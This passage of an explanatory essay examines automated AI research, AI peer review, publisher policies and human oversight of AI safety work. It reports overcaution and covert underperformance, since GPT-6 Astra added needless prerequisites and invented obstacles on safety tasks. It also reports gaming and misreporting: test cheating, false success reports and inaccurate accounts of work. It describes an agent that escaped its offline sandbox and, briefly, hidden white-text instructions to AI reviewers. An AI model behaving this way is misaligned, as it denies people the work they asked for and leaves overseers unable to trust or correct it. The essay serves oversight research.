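Another is to have people audit a random sample of the 1,562 runs that passed. If they audited 300 and found no cheating, the rate among all 1,562 would probably be below 1%, or at most about 16 missed cases. But if the auditors could recognise only half of the cheating, there could be about 31 missed cases, nearly as many as the search found.

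A second monitor could also help. Suppose it finds 30 cases, 26 of which the first monitor had already found. This suggests that the first monitor catches about 87% of cheating, so its 39 cases imply a total of about 45. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. If both monitors miss the same kind of cheating, their findings will overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate will be too low.

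Missed cheating matters less for the study's main results than it might seem. A method that won through luck or by imitating a benchmark should do worse on a held-out benchmark, and these methods held up. However, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and made no choices based on those results. The methods did better than the untrained model in almost every test.

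Petri uses AI models to hold these conversations and grade the answers, so the study's last check still depends partly on AI judgement. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to a Petri score of 65% in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for such a short time, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

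### Trusting what nobody can check alone

People have long relied on research that they couldn't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or judged all the evidence alone. Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if you don't have those reasons and wouldn't understand them. Otherwise, hardly anyone, even among physicists, could know the results of modern physics.

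On this view, it isn't a special defect of AI research that people take much of it on trust. But in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this kind of trust depends on the expert's character. The expert has to be honest, competent and careful, and know the limits of their knowledge.

It is hard to say whether an AI system has a character in this sense. A good track record could show it is competent. Honesty is harder to establish, because an honest expert stays honest even when dishonesty would benefit them. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of OpenAI's o3 kept its promises far less often when it believed its grader rewarded only finishing the task.

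Alvin Goldman asked a more practical question in *Experts* (2001): how can a layperson choose between two experts who disagree? Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence:

- The arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
- How many other experts agree with each side.
- What qualified people think of each expert, including formal credentials.
- Any interests or biases that might affect their judgement.
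- Their track records.

An AI reviewer's arguments are weak evidence that its judgment is right, because a language model can argue fluently for almost anything. Agreement among AI reviewers is also weak evidence unless they are fairly independent. Goldman made the same point about people. If followers accept whatever their guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Independent tests might provide credentials for AI reviewers, though few AI credentials work like a medical licence. Conflicts of interest are often easy to identify, such as when the company that tests an AI reviewer also sells it.

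Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Someone with no knowledge of astronomy can't judge how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but they can see whether the eclipse happens. AI can earn trust in the same way wherever its research leads to predictions that outsiders can check. A grower can see whether the tomato program works without knowing any statistics. A claim about crop diversity over the next 50 years is much harder to check.

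In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the scientific community's practice of *organised scepticism*, which means withholding judgement until the evidence is in and scrutinising every claim. He thought fraud was rare in science mainly because experts checked each other's work, not because scientists were unusually virtuous.

A community of AI systems might produce reliable work even if no single system deserved much trust, but only if they are really sceptical of each other's work. Human scientists can gain a reputation by exposing a rival's mistake, while an AI reviewer may gain nothing by finding one. Some AI reviewers are too lenient with weak papers. Developers could reward AI critics for finding errors that somebody later confirms, although that still requires a way to confirm them.

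Merton also held that scientists should judge a claim on its merits, whoever made it. By that standard, a conference is wrong to reject a sound paper only because AI wrote it.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scrutiny works only if the critics don't all share the same assumptions. In one of her examples, from the study of human evolution, some researchers saw ancient chipped stones as tools that men had made for hunting, while others pointed out that women could have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants. The stones couldn't settle the question because each group interpreted them with different assumptions. As long as everyone assumed that hunting had driven human evolution, they could easily mistake that assumption for evidence.

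Longino therefore set four conditions a community must meet for its results to deserve to count as objective. It must have recognised places for criticism and shared standards for judging that criticism. Its members must change their views in response, and they must take qualified critics seriously whatever their social position.

AI systems could meet several of these conditions. They can criticise each other's papers on a public site and apply published standards, and they revise their work readily, perhaps too readily. Giving them different standpoints is harder. Developers can tell one model to act as a statistician and another as a farmer, but both may have learned the same assumptions from much the same text. In the tomato study, every model might predict that poor light makes photographs darker. A grower might know that people use a flash in poor light, which causes glare instead.

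People share assumptions too, and a group of statisticians from one university might all miss the glare in a greenhouse. But somebody who works there every day has evidence that isn't in any model's training data, which is a good reason to include people from outside the field when auditing AI research.

### What publishers require

Publishers' rules mostly make a person answer for each paper. NeurIPS (2026) doesn't allow AI systems to be authors, because authors have to take responsibility for the work. Authors can use any tool, but they must verify the result and describe any use of AI that was an important or unusual part of the method. ICLR's main conference goes further and bars papers written purely by AI, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. Yanan Sui, a senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, admitted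 that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect such papers.

arXiv is under even more pressure. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use the site to share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators give each submission only a basic check. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From October, each author can submit only two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

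The limit protects the moderators' time. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, relatively few authors submit many of the low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). In January, arXiv also began requiring an established author to vouch for each new author, who previously needed only an academic email address. Neither rule checks whether a paper is right, but the second adds an established author's judgement of the new one.

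In May 2026, arXiv announced a tougher rule that bans authors for one year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, some authors' papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them, a requirement that usually ends after three papers have passed.

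Dietterich explains that if authors didn't check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). This resembles Goldman's advice to laypeople. A moderator may be unable to judge the experiment but can easily check whether a reference exists, and an invented one is a good sign that the authors were careless elsewhere.

A paper with perfect references may still be badly wrong, especially now that systems such as ScientistTwo find and repair invented references before anyone sees them. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

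Rules for reviewers vary more. The full survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* covers 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals as of May 2026:

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| The venue itself uses AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript. This protects confidentiality but rules out most ways AI could help find errors.

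In 2026, the ICML conference tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it entirely. The other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Kim, Deng and colleagues assigned some papers and reviewers to these policies at random. The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the more permissive rules.

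Many reviewers ignored the rules, so this doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviewing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The true figures could be higher or lower, since only some reviewers responded. Either way, an editor can't be sure that a human formed the judgement in a review.

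NeurIPS avoids part of this problem in its 2026 experiment by giving reviewers an AI tool and recording how they use it. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work without AI, with an AI assistant and little guidance, or with the assistant and more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, then assess each review without knowing which of the three conditions the reviewer was assigned.

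This should show whether AI helps people write reviews that area chairs value. It can't directly show whether AI helps reviewers catch more flaws, because nobody knows in advance which papers are flawed. The organisers could test this by adding a few papers with known flaws, if they could do so without wasting reviewers' time.

### Platforms for AI-written papers

aiXiv, where three votes from five AI reviewers are enough for publication, takes nearly the opposite approach to arXiv. It accepts research proposals as well as finished papers, and its reviewers can consult a database of published research. Zhang and colleagues set the standard for papers at about the level of a conference workshop.

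The platform also scans each submission for hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a positive review in white text on a white background. It gives every accepted paper a permanent identifier and lists the AI model's developer and any person who started the project as the paper's rights holders. This record establishes who gets credit for the paper but doesn't assign responsibility for correcting it if it is wrong.

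Allowing agents to resubmit papers makes the vote less reliable. Suppose each of the five reviewers votes independently and has a 30% chance of approving a flawed paper. The chance that at least three approve it is about 16%. If the agent resubmits the paper twice with better writing but the same flaw, and the reviewers vote afresh each time, the chance that it is accepted on one of the three attempts rises to about 41%. Chen and colleagues counted it as cheating when agents resubmitted an unchanged model for a better score. On a publishing platform, an agent could do much the same while appearing to respond to criticism.

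A platform could reduce this risk by limiting resubmissions or publishing every past vote. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a similar platform that combines AI review with continuing feedback from human and AI readers. Readers might catch what the reviewers missed if enough of them read each paper closely.

Probably none of these publishers would discover the 39 unreported attempts in the tomato study. The paper's references are real and it contains no leftover instructions, so arXiv's ban wouldn't apply, and aiXiv's reviewers would probably approve it.

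At NeurIPS, a named author would be responsible for the paper, which would help if somebody found the flaw later. The conference also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers could see that nobody had asked about other attempts. But authors don't always have to submit their code, and reviewers don't have to read any code they receive.

The flaw would be easy to find if the agent had worked under rules like those in Chen and colleagues' study. Each of the 40 attempts would have a description, written before the result, and a score on a shared list. Publishers could ask for the same record with every paper by a research agent, since a computer can easily keep one.

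## What the loop means for oversight of AI itself

If a closed loop gets the tomato study wrong, growers may end up with a worse program, but the next research agent and AI reviewer are as good as before. Research on AI is different because its results go into building the next agents and reviewers. Suppose an agent tests a way of training models to be honest about their mistakes, but the method only teaches them to sound honest. An AI reviewer approves the study, and the developer uses the method. The next research agent may then be less open about its failures, and the next reviewer may overstate how carefully it checked. This would make it harder for people using these tools to find the original mistake.

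Good results build on each other too, since a better reviewer catches more mistakes in the next study. But a loop that is getting worse can produce papers that its own reviewers rate just as highly.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated Claude's role in the company's AI research and development in a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

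Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work relies on AI judgement, because the company's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic from outside and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the assessment harder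 to check, and said that publishing the details could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. According to the report, Claude also does some of the checking. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before the company adopts them. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Another Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded.

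People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Claude may be getting better at this too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would do next. Claude, which was again the judge, rated the model's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

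### Which safety questions are hard to judge?

Bowkis and colleagues consider a scenario in which one generation of agents helps study whether the next is safe. If the evidence looks good, the new agents help study the generation after that. At each step, researchers combine the evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates how likely it is that the new agent isn't *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

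Their first premise is that such an assessment involves fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise. These include deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable model, combining many uncertain results, and deciding whether a whole body of research has neglected something important. Writing the code for an experiment, by contrast, is a crisp task, because people can check whether it works.

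There is some evidence that people find this difficult. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and cited its earlier research showing that people's estimates on such questions are poorly calibrated.

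This shows that experts can disagree about what safety evidence implies, but it doesn't quite establish the premise. METR's reviewers found the weaknesses by examining the argument, so people could supervise this task. Bowkis and colleagues need examples of tasks on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. The best candidates are tasks that involve judging systems much more capable than any that exist, because nobody has been able to make such judgements and then learn how often they were right.

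### Mistakes without sabotage

The next premise is that serious errors will go undetected without any sabotage, either in single studies or when researchers combine them.

Bowkis and colleagues point to bad behaviour in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. But people detected these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

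OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) offers better evidence. The company's researchers noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model did strangely poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project, on testing models for sabotage, was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model, and then it moved quickly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

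To measure the problem, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI then counted how many items on a hidden list Astra completed.

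Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. OpenAI also recalculated the gap after removing more and more of the runs:

| Runs that OpenAI removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
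| Also runs in which its reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Ethical doubt therefore seems closely linked to the poor work, even where Astra never wrote that it would do less. The link may not be causal, because the runs with ethical doubts may also have differed in other ways. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits OpenAI's leading explanation that Astra was overcautious. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives Astra did not write down.

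Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, suggested that safety research resembles the tasks a model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough for the model to refuse openly. The researcher Neel Nanda responded to people who were less worried by the result, saying that a well-aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

In most of the sessions that had worried researchers, OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag Astra's behaviour as misaligned, and Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. Among staff's everyday requests, OpenAI found explicit decisions to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of those about safety and 0.11% of those about capabilities. The true rates may be higher, since Astra sometimes did poor work in the experiment without stating any decision to do so.

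Poor work by an agent mostly causes delay when the agent is building a tool, but it can make a system look safer than it is when the agent is looking for dangerous flaws. In some cases, Astra left test samples out of a safety evaluation without clearly saying so.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an agent making a full effort would find the flaw in an unsafe system 80% of the time. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 17%. If the agent quietly makes less effort and would find the flaw only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%, but its report could look identical.

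The study partly supports the premise. Automated monitors missed the errors, but people noticed them because they used Astra every day and could compare it with another model. They would be less likely to notice them if they only read Astra's final reports.

### Are AI mistakes harder to find than human ones?

The argument also depends on AI errors being harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, some better supported than others.

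The best supported of these is *optimisation pressure*, as in the earlier example of an agent that learned to avoid only the mistakes its reviewer could recognise. OpenAI found a similar problem in Astra's training, where one automated grader, in certain tests, gave relatively better marks to quietly reduced help than to an open refusal or a full answer. The gap between safety and capabilities work also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that used such graders. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

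Agents may also make *alien mistakes*, which people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Once somebody has thought of this mistake, a simple search will find it. Clues in the wording of a test are harder to check for, since models can sometimes recognise who or what wrote a text. Nobody seems to know how common such mistakes are in real safety research.

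Studies by AI may also be *more correlated*, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Results from the panels of AI judges described earlier support this. People can make the agents' work more varied. When Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of method. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept their ideas varied and produced better results, though it wouldn't necessarily remove assumptions that all nine shared.

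The volume of research is another concern, because more studies mean more errors and more pressure on people to review quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. Auditors can estimate how many studies are flawed by checking a random sample, however large the total. But if they examine each study separately, they may never notice that hundreds depend on the same assumption.

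The last and most speculative reason is that the solution to aligning a superintelligent system may rest on *arguments that people can't follow*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can sometimes trust an argument that nobody has read, but only because a proof checker can verify it. No such checker exists for the claim that a model will behave well in the world.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI errors could turn out easier to find overall, at least for a while. AI reviewers found far more of the errors in clinical trial reports than human reviewers had, and research agents can keep complete records of their work. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

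### Ten reassuring studies

Combining studies can produce a badly wrong answer even when no single study contains a mistake.

Suppose researchers think a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and agents run ten studies of it. Each study has a 0.9 chance of being reassuring if the system is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is unsafe. All ten are reassuring.

If the studies are independent, each one triples the odds that the system is safe. Ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 1 in 59,000 chance that the system is unsafe.

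Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share an assumption that makes them reassuring whether or not the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. The chance of ten reassuring results is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.41 if the system is safe, and
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 if it is unsafe.

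Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.10 / (0.41 + 0.10), or about 1 in 5. Allowing for a small doubt about one assumption makes the estimated risk more than 10,000 times larger.

More studies of the same kind don't solve the problem:

| Studies, all reassuring | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with a 10% chance of the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
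| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 32% |

After about four studies agree that the system is safe, further agreement makes it look more dangerous. If the studies were working properly, even a safe system would produce ten reassuring results in a row only about a third of the time. Ten in a row is therefore evidence that the shared assumption is producing them, and it raises the probability of that from 10% to 39%.

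A single worrying result would help. If nine studies were reassuring and one was not, the assumption couldn't have forced all the results, and the chance of danger would fall to about 1 in 2,800. Nobody should take this figure literally, because real assumptions are rarely all-or-nothing. But it suggests that researchers should seek evidence that their studies can produce a worrying result, for example by running them on a model they know to be unsafe.

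The answer also depends heavily on the 10% chance of a shared assumption. If that chance is 1% instead, the chance of danger after ten reassuring studies falls to about 3%. Someone has to choose the figure, usually without data, and that choice is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

### Can developers learn from failures?

The last premise is that developers can't safely rely on trial and error to correct these mistakes. Many researchers now doubt this. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can strengthen their safeguards gradually as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough, writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

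Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. New models need enormous investment, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. If this continues, a very dangerous model should come after slightly less dangerous ones whose failures serve as warnings.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case that fits this view. OpenAI says it let some staff use a model that could work on tasks for a long time, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

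Bowkis and colleagues could cite the same case. The tests that OpenAI ran before letting staff use the model are the kind of evidence that goes into a safety assessment, and they missed the problem. The company could learn from actual use because the failures were visible and did limited damage.

So the premise is much weaker for today's models than for the first system able to do irreversible harm. For that system, trial and error helps only if failures in earlier models give enough warning. Failures like Astra's may give very little, because a small drop in the quality of safety research is easy to miss. Faster development also leaves less time to learn from each generation.

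### Starting with what people can measure

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a real chance of safely handing alignment research to AI, though he takes seriously the ways it could fail. He distinguishes judging research by its *output* from judging it by the *process* that produced it. A person who can't follow a paper might still trust it if they have good evidence about how the AI that wrote it was trained and how it behaves on similar work.

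Carlsmith also distinguishes between empirical research, which is based on experiments, and conceptual research, which relies more on arguments that experiments can't directly settle. Empirical work is easier to evaluate, so AI could do more of it first. The results might help people understand how models generalise and find better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

Wen and colleagues similarly advise, on a smaller scale, automating measurable problems while people design the measures. If agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, the problem they studied, it could help with less measurable work.

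These are good reasons to start with measurable problems, but they don't remove the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A task that seems crisp can involve many fuzzy choices. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and what counts as a failure.

Trusting the process also requires knowing how far good behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't confirm that the training worked unless they have another way to judge the new tests.

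Automating measurable problems first could also speed up the development of powerful AI more than the work of making it safe, because capabilities research is usually easier to measure than alignment research. In one week of July 2026, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. The higher share for AI-driven work is mildly encouraging, although some safety research needs people's time more than computing power.

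Agents may eventually design the measures too. A flaw in a measure affects every study that tries to improve the score, so designing them is probably one of the last jobs people should hand over.

### What debate can and can't do

*Scalable oversight* tries to solve the problem more directly, by helping people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In one proposal, called *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person picks the winner.

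Suppose one debater argues that a new model is honest because it admitted its mistakes in 500 tests. The other replies that the model knew these were tests, and points to a transcript where the model says so. The person judging the debate now has one transcript to read instead of 500. A debater can win by finding the weakest step in the other's case, so each has a reason to look for it. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim will have some weak step that a person can recognise once a debater points it out.

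Other proposals also break up a hard judgement. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help a person evaluate a system, and developers train those assistants with help from simpler ones. In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a question among several AI helpers and combines their answers. A new model then learns to do the same work by itself.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of these methods would work for safety assessments. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate.

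Some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement. For example, researchers often study *model organisms*, models deliberately given some bad trait. A debate might depend on how much an experiment on a small deceptive model reveals about a much more capable one. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, but most methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Dividing the question still helps if its parts are easier than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often this is true in alignment.

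The other problem is combining the answers. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so one bad step defeats it. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that may depend on each other. In the ten-study example, a person could judge every study correctly and still think the risk was 1 in 59,000 when it was 1 in 5, because they treated the studies as independent.

A debater could help by pointing out the shared assumption. The judge would then have to decide whether the chance that it distorts the results is closer to 1%, which makes the risk 3%, or 10%, which makes it 19%. But if both debaters share the assumption, neither is likely to raise it.

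Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of studies that people have to combine. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Or agents could run a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has learned. Developers could score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would make the research much easier to read, but if the original conclusions were wrong, new studies that scored well would repeat the mistake.

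Researchers can at least test these methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If debate helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, that is evidence that it works. The evidence is weaker for questions that experts also get wrong.

### What is left for people to do

*When AI builds itself* predicts that people will stop writing code and only review it, until Claude writes it faster than they can read it. One Anthropic employee already describes the division of work as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them". As people check fewer results themselves, they oversee research mainly by choosing questions, setting measures, auditing samples and stopping the AI's work. Each of these methods leaves people less able to see what the AI does, understand it or correct it.

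People who only choose the questions still control the direction of research, but they may come to understand less of it. Researchers learn which results look odd and which ideas are likely to fail by running experiments. Another employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Such a person can still change the agents' instructions but may not know what to change.

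Setting measures lets one person influence thousands of studies, but that person sees less of each one. A score covers only what somebody decided to count. For example, Astra's 10% would have looked like an ordinary result on a hard task if OpenAI hadn't also measured its performance on the matching capabilities tasks. People also have to understand the measure very well to stop agents from gaming it.

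Auditing lets people inspect some of the work directly, but only a small part of it. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000, which the system ranks as most urgent. This is a sensible way to find serious problems, but only a random audit that includes unflagged records could estimate how many the system has missed.

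Outside auditors add independence, though they depend on the developer for access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its work from inside. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that, but the public would know only that evidence is missing and couldn't judge it.

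People can also stop the work, and have recently done so. OpenAI abandoned an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model sometimes continued without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and much other use of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

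Stopping agents gets harder as a company relies on them more, because a pause halts more of its research. The company may also have to stop them faster, because 30,000 agents, the number on Anthropic's platform, would do 75,000 hours of work in two and a half hours. Something had visibly gone wrong in both of OpenAI's cases, but a safety assessment based on ten reassuring studies with the same hidden flaw would give nobody a reason to stop.
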